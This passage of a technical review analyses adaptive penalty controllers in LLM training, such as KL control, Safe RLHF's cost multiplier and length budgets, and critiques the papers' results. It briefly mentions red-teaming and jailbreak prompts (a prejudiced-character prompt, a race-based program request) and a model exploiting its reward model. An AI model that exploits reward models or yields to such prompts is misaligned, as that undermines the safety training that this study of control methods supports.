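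SAFE loosens the threshold when reward rises quickly, even if the model is exploiting the reward model. It also requires unrealistically fast reward growth. Even if reward had risen from zero to its final level of about 0.73, the average gain over 2,000 steps would have been under 0.0004 per step. The running total in the PID rule must therefore become negative and tighten the threshold until it reaches its built-in limit, so τ depends less on feedback than it appears to.

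Maity compared SAFE with PPO on a language model with 3 billion parameters, using one dataset and one reward model:

| Measure | PPO | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward over training | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| Mean reward in the last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.729 |
| Standard deviation of reward | 0.079 | 0.029 |
| Falls in reward of more than 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Short-term volatility of the KL estimate | 0.526 | 0.306 |
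| Spikes in the critic's error | 28 | 435 |

SAFE's training was steadier, but its final reward was only 0.4% higher. The paper reports very small p-values for the difference in mean reward, but the tests treat steps within a run as independent observations, so they can't show whether a second pair of runs would differ in the same way. No experiment separates the effect of the controller from that of the two critics, and an earlier version with the critics and a simpler KL penalty earned less reward than PPO.

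The KL figures are also doubtful. SAFE's mean KL is 0.173 in one table and −0.053 in another. The earlier version averaged −0.241 over 2,000 steps, which is too far below zero to be sampling noise. More likely, the model's text was sampled from a different distribution than the one used to score it, for example because the sampling temperature was different. If so, the controller wasn't regulating KL. SAFE is at most a promising result from one configuration, and Maity doesn't claim that it generalises.

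### DualLoop-DPO

*Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs* (Chai, 2026) adjusts β in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO trains a language model on pairs of answers, one of which people or another model preferred. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against the reference model, and β determines how strongly.

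DualLoop-DPO changes β at two speeds. The fast loop multiplies it by 1 + 4H, where H measures the model's uncertainty on the current batch, so an H of 0.25 doubles β for that batch. The slow loop, which resembles Ziegler's controller, multiplies a base value by exp(0.01e), where e is the relative error of a smoothed KL measurement, and does nothing while KL is within 10% of its target.

The slow loop raises β when KL is too high, but in a run too short for the model to converge, this could increase the model's drift from the reference. Once the model has converged, a higher β means a smaller divergence, as in ordinary RLHF. But early in DPO training, the gradient is proportional to β, so a higher β can move the model away from the reference faster, as Chai points out. Chai trained for only 120 steps on about 300 pairs and doesn't report the KL that the models reached, so the results don't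 show whether the slow loop reduced or increased the drift.

With two language models as judges, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DualLoop-DPO won 86.3% of comparisons against a fixed β, 86.0% against a gradually changing β, and 87.0% against the starting model on 200 prompts. Against two other methods that adapt β, it won about 91% of comparisons with one judge, but only about 64% with the other.

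These win rates are not very consistent with one another. In a preliminary test with 50 prompts, the best fixed β beat the starting model in 92% of comparisons according to one judge and 84% according to the other. If DualLoop-DPO beat that fixed β 86% of the time, a standard model of pairwise preferences would predict a win rate of about 98% against the starting model, not 87%. Judges' preferences don't have to follow such a model, but the gap is a reason not to treat the percentages as a measure of quality.

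Removing the fast loop reduced the win rate from 86% to 80%, and removing KL smoothing reduced it to 78%. All training runs used one random seed, so differences of this size could come from chance variation in training. There was no human evaluation. On a safety test, the judges preferred DualLoop-DPO to the starting model only 30.5% of the time.

### Distance is not harm

A KL target limits how far a model moves from its reference model, but not in which direction. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful kind of answer with probability p. A model that always gives that kind of answer, and keeps the same relative probabilities among those answers, has a KL of log(1/p) from the reference model. A target of 6 nats therefore allows a model to always give a kind of answer that the reference model gives about once in 400 times. A target of 10 nats allows the same for a kind of answer that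 the reference model gives about once in 22,000 times.

The average over prompts can hide even more. If a model made the 6-nat change on 1% of prompts and stayed the same on the rest, its average KL would be only 0.06 nats. A harmless change in tone or formatting, however, could use up most of the KL budget.

Ziegler and colleagues saw the difference by accident. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, but training still kept the model close to natural language. Human labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only such text, fluently, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a training run, as workers on Toyota's production lines can.

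## The safety-cost coefficient in Safe RLHF and its successors

A KL penalty doesn't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, so a limit on harm needs its own measurement. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and adjusted the weight λ of the harm score while the language model was learning. The later methods in this section either try to make that adjustment more stable or drop it.

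### A cost score with a meaningful zero

Paid annotators first marked each answer as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories of harm such as violence and privacy violation. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

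The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons alone. These determine only the differences between scores, since adding 5 to every score would change no comparison. A cost limit needs an absolute scale, so the cost model C also learns from the safety labels. For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful answer and y_l the less harmful one, its training loss is:

−log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l))

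Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The comparison term gives the more harmful answer the higher cost. The label terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, the language model became much less harmless.

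The original goal in Safe RLHF was for every answer to have a cost of at most zero. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so the paper limits the average cost instead. In this report's notation, the cost limit d was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Even a limit of −3 lets safe answers offset harmful ones, so Peng, Guo and colleagues raise λ only for positive costs in Rectified Policy Optimization.

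### A multiplier that moves with its own square

For each answer, the language model's objective combines the reward r, the cost c and the KL penalty:

(r − λc) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(π_θ / π_ref)

Stooke and colleagues used the same division by 1 + λ to keep the size of the learner's updates steady. Dai and colleagues assign half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost before dividing, so the penalty's weight stays at β/2 for any λ. The weight of helpfulness shrinks as λ grows, so a higher λ also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to it.

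The overseer updates the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (J_C − d)

Using the logarithm keeps λ positive without a floor. The extra factor of λ comes from the chain rule, because the slope of λ(J_C − d) with respect to ln λ is λ(J_C − d). For small updates, λ itself changes by about αλ²(J_C − d), so the overseer is slow when λ is small and abrupt when λ is large. With α = 0.04, the value in the second and third rounds, one update has these effects:

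| λ before | λ after, if cost is 3 over the limit | λ after, if cost is 3 under the limit | Weight of cost, λ/(1 + λ): before, after a rise, after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.099 | 9%, 9%, 9% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 50%, 53%, 47% |
| 5 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 83%, 90%, 73% |
| 20 | 220 | 1.8 | 95%, 99.5%, 64% |

Ordinary dual ascent would move λ by 0.12 in every row. Dividing by 1 + λ makes large rises in λ nearly harmless, because the weight of cost can't exceed 100%, but it doesn't protect against large falls. At λ = 20, a single measurement well under the limit cuts the weight of cost by about a third.

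The accounting identity for violations also changes. When the updates are small, the rule lowers 1/λ by α(J_C − d) each time, so 1/λ is now the running total:

v_0 + v_1 + … + v_{T−1} ≈ (1/λ_0 − 1/λ_T) / α

At α = 0.04, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 takes a total excess of 225, compared with 22.5 under dual ascent. Raising it from 1 to 10 takes 22.5, compared with 225 under dual ascent.

A long safe period therefore has a lasting effect. Suppose λ starts at 1 and the cost stays 1 below its limit for 100 updates. Under dual ascent, λ would reach its floor of zero after 25 updates and the other 75 would have no effect, so a total excess of 25 over the limit would bring λ back to 1. Under the logarithmic rule, 1/λ rises from 1 to 5, and λ needs a total excess of 100 to recover. If a harmful shortcut emerges late in training, the overseer responds more slowly the longer the model has been safe.

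Near a resting point, the rule is better behaved than the factor of λ² suggests, because the division by 1 + λ also weakens the model's response. If the model settles between updates, the derivation behind the variance formula gives a loop gain of:

(2α/β) · (λ/(1 + λ))² · (Var(c) + Cov(r, c))

Cov(r, c) is the covariance of reward and cost, which is positive when more harmful answers tend to be more helpful. As λ grows, the middle factor approaches 1. With β = 0.1, the factor 2α/β was 0.2 in the first round, when α was 0.01, and is 0.8 when α = 0.04.

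The language model's step size was 0.00000965, so the multiplier's was about 1,000 times larger in the first round and 4,000 times larger afterwards. As with the robot software, the two step sizes are in different units, and their ratio overstates how fast the multiplier adjusted. But they don't follow the schedule in the convergence proofs, where the multiplier's steps shrink relative to the learner's. The model and the multiplier updated in turn, which helps stability. The multiplier's updates used a moving average of the cost, which reduces noise but adds delay. Dai and colleagues don't give the length of the averaging window, so the lag can't be calculated.

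### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model from early 2023. After three rounds of training, the share of its answers to their test prompts that annotators marked as harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Its Elo rating, calculated from human judges' choices between pairs of answers, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

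Safe RLHF changed other parts of training as well as the multiplier. In each round, annotators labelled new answers from the latest model, and the researchers retrained the reward and cost models on them. The model from the previous round became the new reference model, which reset the KL divergence to zero. The cost limit fell from 0 to −3 after the first round, and the weight on ordinary supervised training fell from 8 to 2 and then to 1.

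Red-teaming began in the second round, because the model already handled most of the existing safety prompts. Researchers attacked the latest model and added the kinds of prompt that worked. Some asked it to play a prejudiced character, and one asked for a Python program that judged government officials by race. Dai and colleagues say this helped make the models more harmless. The test set included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so it partly measured resistance to the same kinds of attack. No experiment repeated the three rounds without the new prompts or with a constant λ, so it is unknown how much of the fall to 2.45% came from the multiplier rather than the rest of the procedure.

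Safe RLHF compares its adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the resulting models. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better on balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

That result is stronger than we would expect from theory. With a KL penalty, a model that can represent any probability distribution has one optimum for each λ, so training with a fixed weight equal to the final λ should produce the same model. Adjusting λ during training should remove the need to search for that weight, but it shouldn't produce a better model. The fixed weights tested may have missed the best value, or training may have stopped before the model converged, so that the earlier values of λ still affected the result.

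The comparison may also have changed the strength of the KL penalty. The fixed-weight score is r − νc, where ν is the weight, without Safe RLHF's division by 1 + ν. If β stayed at 0.1, the KL penalty relative to the reward and cost terms was as strong as in Safe RLHF at ν = 1, but about 50 times weaker at ν = 100. Some of the damage at high weights could then have come from the policy drifting too far from the reference model.

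### Calculating the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues argue that updating the model and λ together is often unstable and sensitive to settings. RedRFT supports this with its report, described earlier, of severe oscillation in λ when the step size is badly chosen. Huang and colleagues also argue that if the model has taken only a small step since λ last changed, the slope used to update λ is inaccurate. Training the model until it settles after each change in λ would fix this, but retraining a large model that many times takes a lot of compute.

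Their method, one-shot dualisation, finds λ without training the model at all. Because the settled response has an exact formula, so does the upper bound g(λ):

g(λ) = β · E_x [ log E_{y ∼ π_ref} [ exp((r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d)) / β) ] ]

The inner average is over answers from the reference model, which already exists. For the earlier choice between policy A (reward 10, cost 4) and policy B (reward 6, cost 0), with a limit of 1 and β = 1, the formula becomes:

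g(λ) = log(½e^(10 − 3λ) + ½e^(6 + λ))

Its lowest point is at λ = 1 + (log 3)/4, or about 1.27. Dual ascent would reach the same value only by letting the learner break the limit for a while.

For a language model, the method has two stages:

1. Sample answers from the reference model, score each one for reward and cost, and find the λ that minimises g. Huang and colleagues used 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
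2. Train the model once with that λ. They used DPO, with preferences generated from the combined score r − λc.

The same scores can be reused for other cost limits and other values of β. A variant first trains one model for helpfulness and one for safety, then uses the changes in their answer probabilities as scores, so it needs no reward or cost model.

Huang and colleagues tested eight safety targets, each stated as an improvement over the reference model. Their predictions from the stored scores matched the trained models' improvements well, and the models nearly met their targets. Botong Zhang, Shuo Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning*, found larger errors, with one-shot models falling short of small targets and overshooting large ones.

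Sampling may explain part of the overshoot. Reweighting 128 answers can't represent a model whose KL divergence from the reference on a prompt exceeds log 128, or about 4.9 nats, and it can't include an answer safer than the safest in the sample. For a demanding target, the calculation may therefore underestimate how much safety a given λ would produce and yield a λ that is too high. The overshoot may also occur because a real network doesn't reach the response given by the formula.

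One-shot dualisation removes the feedback loop, so λ can't oscillate. But nothing corrects λ if the trained model turns out more harmful or more cautious than predicted.

### Training longer between updates

Botong Zhang and colleagues restore the feedback but slow it down. Their multi-shot method trains the model with λ fixed, measures its safety, updates λ, and trains again. Two-timescale methods were designed to avoid this nested loop, but it is practical here because the method starts from the one-shot solution and so needs few updates.

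In practice, the model trains for one epoch of DPO (one pass through the data) between changes in λ. This brings it closer to its settled response than the few gradient steps in Safe RLHF do, but it doesn't fully get there. Li and colleagues point out that the inner training problem isn't convex for a neural network and is solved only approximately. The overseer's slope therefore still has some error, though less of it comes from lag. Overshoot is also still possible if α is too large.

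*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) updates λ alongside DPO, using a model already trained for reward to supply the reward information. It proves bounds on lost reward and on violations, but leaves open the case in which the policy is a parameterised network. *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) replaces the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that rises steeply as the cost approaches its limit. A standard barrier of strength μ acts like a multiplier equal to μ divided by the remaining slack. This implied multiplier responds immediately and has no running total to wind up. Starting with a very small μ makes training unstable, so the method starts with a larger μ and reduces it by a constant factor after each round of training.

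### Does the optimistic method solve a real problem?

Li and colleagues keep the joint updates but make them optimistic, so that each side's update uses a prediction of the other's next update. In their motivating example, the objective is bilinear, a product of the two sides' variables. This is the undamped case from the section on oscillation, in which plain simultaneous updates spiral outwards at any step size.

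The KL penalty in RLHF provides some damping. Li and colleagues recognise that it gives the objective curvature in the policy, but they point out that the objective is still linear in λ, so the standard convergence guarantee, which requires curvature in both the policy and λ, doesn't apply. This rules out only that guarantee, since curvature in the policy alone can be enough for convergence.

Their second example is the two-answer test described earlier, which includes a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and uses a step size of 0.6 on both sides. Plain updates diverged there, while optimistic ones converged. Near the solution, the plain updates can be worked out by hand. Let u be the error in the log-odds of the costlier answer and v the error in λ. If both sides use each other's old value, one step is:

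u ← 0.97u − 0.6v

v ← v + 0.126u

The 0.97 is the damping factor from the KL penalty (1 − 0.6 × 0.05), and 0.126 is the multiplier's step size times the variance of the cost (0.6 × 0.21). With simultaneous updates, each step multiplies the swings by √(0.97 + 0.6 × 0.126), or 1.023, so they grow about 2%. If λ instead updates after the policy, using the policy's new value, the factor is √0.97, or 0.985, and the swings die out. They also die out with simultaneous updates if the multiplier's step size is below 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24.

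The divergence therefore comes from a large step size combined with simultaneous updates. Safe RLHF and the general framework in which Li and colleagues place it both alternate their updates, so the example doesn't show that alternating methods of this kind are unstable.

The theorem guarantees that if the model can choose its probabilities freely, the last iterate of the optimistic method converges to the solution, and a bound on its error shrinks by a constant factor at every step. This holds when the method starts from the reference model, as it usually does, and not just near the solution. The permitted step sizes depend only on the number of constraints and the largest possible score, whereas the local stability condition depends on the variance of the cost at the solution, which is not known in advance.

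For a parameterised model, the guarantee is convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution. The neighbourhood's size depends on errors in the updates and on the smallest probability the model gives to any answer. That probability is extremely small for long answers, so the guarantee may be of little use for a real language model.

Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. To push the plain method into instability, they used large step sizes of 0.00005 for the model and 0.5 for the multiplier, which are about 5 times and at least 12 times the ones Dai and colleagues used. The optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive reward, while the plain version ended less safe. This is evidence that the optimistic version works with badly chosen step sizes, but not that it has an advantage over a plain method with suitable ones.

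The experiment also differs from the theorem, because only the multiplier's update was optimistic and the model used ordinary PPO. The overseer replaced its current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. Summed over T updates, starting from an initial gradient g_0, this gives:

(g_1 + … + g_T) + g_T − g_0

The bracket is the usual running total and g_T depends only on the present, so this is proportional-integral control with equal gains, applied to ln λ. The experiment therefore suggests that the proportional term that steadied the robots' multipliers can also help with a language model.

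### A fixed penalty above the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue against adjusting λ. Guarantees for the usual method often cover only an average over training, and nobody can average the parameters of a large model and expect the average behaviour. Tuning the multiplier's updates also takes effort. They propose a constant penalty that applies only to the excess:

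J_R − λ · max(0, J_C − d)

A penalty that applies only beyond the limit differs from the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tested, which kept penalising the model after it had met the limit. For the toy car with a limit of 4 collisions, the right fine on every collision is 6, and a fine of 8 would reduce collisions to 2. If only collisions beyond the fourth are fined, a fine of 8 or more leaves the car at exactly 4. The designer therefore doesn't have to find the exact penalty, as long as it is high enough.

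Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. They treat rewards as non-negative in the proof. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the same argument requires λ to be at least 2R_max/ε. The guarantee applies to average cost, as in Safe RLHF, and only to the best policy, which training may not find.

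Although λ is fixed, the effective multiplier is 0 when J_C is below the limit d and λ when J_C is above it. The penalty λ · max(0, J_C − d) is exactly what results from the abrupt switching described in the first section, with λ as the largest permitted multiplier. The method is the opposite extreme from two-timescale training because its overseer responds instantly and has no memory. It can't wind up, but the push on the learner jumps at the limit.

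In the worked example with a single learner parameter, where the cost limit is 0.2 and the right multiplier is 0.8, a penalty of 1 on the excess keeps the cost between about 0.18 and 0.28. With a penalty of 30, the cost drops to about −2.7 each time it crosses the limit, then takes 15 steps to rise back. PPO limits the size of each policy update, so a language model wouldn't change so sharply, but a penalty well above the right value can still make it too cautious.

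Pandit and colleagues compared a fixed λ with a varying one in an ablation. With λ fixed at 30, all tested answers scored as safe, including answers to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Helpfulness dropped considerably, because the penalty also suppressed safe but borderline answers. With λ varying between 3 and 10, nearly half of the previously unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts became safe. The fixed penalty was 3 to 10 times as large as the varying one, so we can't tell from this comparison whether adjusting λ helps or hurts. For their main model, they chose a constant λ by trying several values, a search that adjusting the multiplier is supposed to make unnecessary.

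In the main test, human judges compared the model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate was 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, 106 of its answers scored as safe, compared with 22 from Safe RLHF, although the cost model that scored the answers had also been used to train the model.

That cost model is the main obstacle to interpreting the results. Pandit and colleagues replaced Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled answers, arguing that the original reacted to alarming words instead of meaning. In one case, it scored a refusal as unsafe because of the words "dangerous and unethical", which described social engineering. Of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, the original cost model marked 94 as safe, while the new classifier marked 786, of which an expert confirmed 714. Dai and colleagues had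 measured about 85% accuracy for their later cost models, but on their own data.

An overseer using a cost model with this bias would keep λ too high, just as a faulty collision counter makes the toy car's fine settle at the wrong value. A better cost model could therefore improve both safety and helpfulness under either kind of penalty.

Pandit and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of the bias, but it doesn't fit Safe RLHF's published loss. They argue that five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels, so the comparisons could outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. In their example, one safe answer has a cost of −0.9 and a slightly less safe one ends up at about 0.1. But the published loss includes both answers' labels with every comparison, so the labels aren't outnumbered and the second answer's cost would settle at −0.45, which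 is still safe. The bias they measured must have another cause, such as too few training examples of safe answers about dangerous subjects.

Pandit and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the penalty's effect from the cost model's. One way would be to compare training runs that use the new cost model with an adjusted multiplier and with a fixed one, allowing the adjusted multiplier to rise as high as the fixed one.

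## Length budgets for reasoning models

Length budgets show more clearly how the update rule behaves because a program can count the tokens in an answer exactly, whereas a learned cost model can misjudge harm.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and training often makes them write more than they need. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, found that responses kept getting longer even on simple questions the model already answered correctly on its first attempt. Training can also shorten responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained only on the correctness of its final answers shortened its responses almost to nothing, while one trained with a richer reward but no length penalty lengthened them without limit.

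Many large training recipes use a fixed length penalty or interrupt the model when it runs too long, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found no gain from replacing interruptions with a penalty. An adjusted penalty instead uses dual ascent. With a budget of B tokens and an average length L̄ in the current batch, the overseer updates:

λ ← λ + α (L̄/B − 1), kept between 0 and a ceiling Λ

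If answers average 3,000 tokens against a budget of 2,000, λ rises by 0.5α.

### Charging only for the excess

With a length budget of B, the usual Lagrangian would give an answer of length L the reward r − λ(L/B − 1), where r is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This rewards the model for every token it saves, even when it is already under budget. On a hard problem where every attempt fails, the shortest attempt gets the highest reward.

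In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this version on a small mathematics model with a budget of 550 tokens. Average length fell below 10 tokens during training, and accuracy dropped from 40% to 8%. The overseer then lowered λ, and the model recovered to almost the same accuracy and length as under the LACONIC method. The early collapse did more lasting harm to a second model, whose final answers averaged 3,281 tokens, compared with 2,119 under LACONIC.

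LACONIC charges the model only for tokens beyond the budget:

reward = r − λ · max(0, L/B − 1)

The overseer still updates λ from the average over all answers, including those under budget. If it used only the excess, λ could never fall, as happens in Rectified Policy Optimization.

The learner and the overseer no longer optimize the same Lagrangian, so the usual argument that λ moves towards the best upper bound doesn't apply. Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove convergence separately, assuming that the model settles fully at each λ and that its average length falls continuously as λ rises. Their largest permitted step size corresponds to a loop gain of 1, above which λ would start to overshoot. They also show that penalizing only the excess length lowers reward by at most B/L_max, where L_max is the longest answer allowed. They call this bound conservative, and for a budget of 2,000 and a maximum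 of 4,000 it allows a loss of 50 percentage points of accuracy, which makes it too weak to be useful there.

### A ceiling that keeps correct answers ahead

If λ is too high, a short wrong answer can beat a long correct one. A wrong answer within the budget scores 0, and a correct answer of length L scores 1 − λ(L − B)/B. The correct answer stays ahead if λ < B/(L − B). The condition is strictest for the longest possible answer, which gives the ceiling:

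Λ = B / (L_max − B)

With a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the ceiling Λ is 1 for a budget of 2,000 and 1/3 for a budget of 1,000. The ceiling therefore falls as the budget tightens, which is when the overseer is likely to need a higher λ. The convergence proof assumes that some λ below the ceiling is enough to meet the budget.

Training can make a correct answer less likely even when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. LACONIC trains with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct answers, which score 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2 after a length penalty, and three wrong ones, which score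 0. The third correct answer scores below the group's average of 0.255, so the penalty lowers its advantage from 1 to −0.17 and training makes it less likely.

*SmartThinker* (2026) prevents this by limiting λ separately for each group. In the example, that limit would reduce the penalties by about 10%. But if every answer in a group is correct, no positive λ can satisfy the condition, because the longest answer must score below average.

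Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what λ does. If a prompt's three sampled answers are all correct and exceed the budget by 0%, 50% and 100%, their advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 whether λ is 0.3 or 0.001, because the division cancels λ. On such prompts, any positive λ has the same effect. Its size matters only when a prompt has both correct and wrong answers.

### LACONIC's results

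Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps with a budget of 2,000 tokens. The trained model averaged 50.28% pass@1 (the share of questions answered correctly on the first attempt) on four mathematics benchmarks, using 2,462 tokens per answer. The original model scored 51.06% with 5,176 tokens.

Accuracy changed more on some benchmarks than it did on average. It fell by 4.0 points on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, and by 3.0 on Olympiad problems, but rose by 4.1 on the Minerva benchmark. The 4,000-token maximum during training also accounted for part of the reduction in length. With that maximum and no length penalty, GRPO reduced the average length to 3,484 tokens, although accuracy fell to 48.40%.

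The maximum also makes the overseer's measurement too low for long answers. Training cuts off any answer that reaches 4,000 tokens, so one that would have run to 10,000 is recorded as 4,000. The evaluation allowed 32,000 tokens, and the model's answers to AIME problems averaged 3,976, nearly twice the budget.

The next comparison uses the same starting model with a budget of 1,000:

| Multiplier | Pass@1 | Tokens per answer |
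|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| Fixed at 0.001 | 46.76% | 3,396 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 45.58% | 2,897 |
| Fixed at 0.05 | 41.53% | 1,528 |
| Adjusted | 47.05% | 1,643 |

At similar lengths, the adjusted multiplier gave 5.5 points more accuracy than the fixed weight of 0.05. As with Safe RLHF, this advantage is bigger than theory predicts for a model that fully converges, so the path λ took probably mattered. The switch effect also doesn't fully explain the results, since a λ of 0.001 barely shortened the answers. That λ lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs, so smaller differences are weak evidence.

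### Leash: an adjusted penalty against a constant one

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same rule. It gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, subtracts λ times the relative excess, and clips the total to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer already scores −1, so clipping cancels its length penalty. The penalty therefore lowers the scores of correct answers only, and never below the score of a wrong one.

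They trained each model twice, once with λ adjusted and once with λ fixed at its starting value. The table gives average accuracy and length on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Model and target length | Constant λ: accuracy | Constant λ: tokens | Adjusted λ: accuracy | Adjusted λ: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 | 31.5% | 6,635 | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 | 73.5% | 15,953 | 74.6% | 14,428 |
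| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 | 69.9% | 12,072 | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The adjusted penalty did better in the first two rows and made almost no difference in the third. On general knowledge and science questions, the larger model with the 12,000-token target was slightly more accurate under the constant penalty (71.2%) than under the adjusted one (70.4%). Each comparison includes only one constant, so a better constant might have closed the gap in the first two rows.

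All six averages exceed their targets, although the smaller model was well under its target on the training problems. A model that meets its budget on one set of problems can therefore exceed it on a harder set.

### Why the length did not come back

The smaller model's answers averaged about 9,000 tokens at the start of its run. λ rose from 0.1, peaked near step 150, and was close to zero by about step 450. Average length fell and settled near 2,000 tokens, half the target.

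The accounting identity gives the average length over those 450 steps. λ fell by about 0.1 overall, and α was 0.005, so the relative excesses add up to about −20, or −4.4% per step. The average was therefore about 3,800 tokens, close to the target of 4,000, because the long answers early on and the short ones later almost cancelled out. This is windup again, since λ stayed positive for about 300 steps after the average had met the target.

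Ordinarily, length would climb again as the penalty disappeared. In three other experiments it did:

- The mathematics model that had collapsed to under 10 tokens returned to several hundred once λ fell.
- Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, repeatedly lowered the maximum answer length from 16,384 tokens to 8,192 and raised it again. Answers shortened and lengthened with it.
- Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, gave no reward to answers over 4,000 tokens. One run got stuck at about 2,000. When they discarded prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, length first fell and then climbed back towards the limit.

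In the first two cases, longer answers clearly earned more reward. Near-empty answers were mostly wrong, and a low maximum length cuts off solutions to hard problems that would otherwise succeed. In Leash, nearly every training answer was already within the target, so the model rarely produced a longer one and had little chance to learn whether it would help. Leash also used no KL penalty to draw the model back towards its original, wordier style.

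The DLER experiment suggests another cause. Late in training, the model answered almost 40% of prompts correctly in all 16 attempts, and Liu, Dong and colleagues argue that training on these easy prompts made its responses too short. Removing the prompts restored the length, but their influence must have been indirect, because such prompts have no direct effect on the update under the reward used. Leash didn't discard such prompts during training.

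The length might also have returned later. *Ring-Zero* found that answers grow even on easy questions, and λ in the Leash run had only just reached zero by step 450.

A slow overseer can do lasting damage if length doesn't recover by itself. The proofs assume that the model's settled length depends only on the current λ, so an overshoot disappears when λ comes down. Here, with λ near zero, answers were 9,000 tokens long in the untrained model but 2,000 at the end. This suggests that settled length also depends on the run's history, as it does for a learner with several stable behaviours. Dual ascent can't correct this, because λ can't go below zero to reward longer answers. Once λ is at zero and length is under the target, the overseer makes no further changes, as if the run had finished. A proportional term would help by reducing λ as soon as length fell below the target, instead of 300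 steps later.

The shorter answers didn't obviously hurt the Leash model, which scored 0.8 points higher than the original. But leaving available tokens unused can lower accuracy. With LACONIC, raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens increased accuracy from 47.05% to 50.28%.

### Step sizes and the learner's pace

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Disagree*, used Leash's update as a baseline for a model that answers questions about videos. The baseline's multiplier started at 1, with a step size of 0.01 and a ceiling of 5. They tuned the length target until the baseline's answers were about as long as their own method's, which sets separate weights for each prompt. In a test of finding when an event happens, the baseline located 40.2% of events with 556 tokens per answer, compared with 43.4% and 579 tokens for their method. They argue that a single λ applies the same trade-off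 to every prompt, although only some answers can be shortened safely. The baseline still compares well with fixed weights, which gave 37.8% at 468 tokens and 40.6% at 846.

The step sizes in these papers are hard to compare directly because the rewards and targets differ. A common measure is the price of 1,000 extra tokens, as a share of the reward difference between a correct and a wrong answer. The table shows how many updates it takes to raise that price by 10 percentage points when answers are 50% over the target:

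| Method | Target, in tokens | Step size α | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LACONIC, slowest | 1,500 | 0.001 | 300 |
| LACONIC, fastest | 1,500 | 0.01 | 30 |
| Leash, smaller model | 4,000 | 0.005 | 320 |
| Leash, larger model | 12,000 | 0.005 | 960 |
| Leash, larger model | 8,000 | 0.05 | 64 |
| Video baseline | 2,500 | 0.01 | 100 |

The SIRI experiment suggests how quickly the learner responds. It used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and learning rate as Leash, and varied the length limit smoothly over cycles of 640 steps. Answer length reached its peaks and troughs about 100 to 200 steps after the limit did. If the learner closes a constant fraction of the gap to its target length at each step, a lag of 100 steps means that it needs about 150 steps to close 63% of the gap. A lag above 160 steps, a quarter of the cycle, would mean that it responds even more slowly than this simple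 model allows.

By the earlier rule, the overseer would have to respond at least four times more slowly than this to avoid swings, taking about 600 steps or more. Its actual response time also depends on how strongly length reacts to λ, which none of the papers measured. But in the Leash run, λ rose and fell within 450 steps, so the overseer and the learner were probably adjusting at similar speeds, even though the step size for λ was 5,000 times the learner's.

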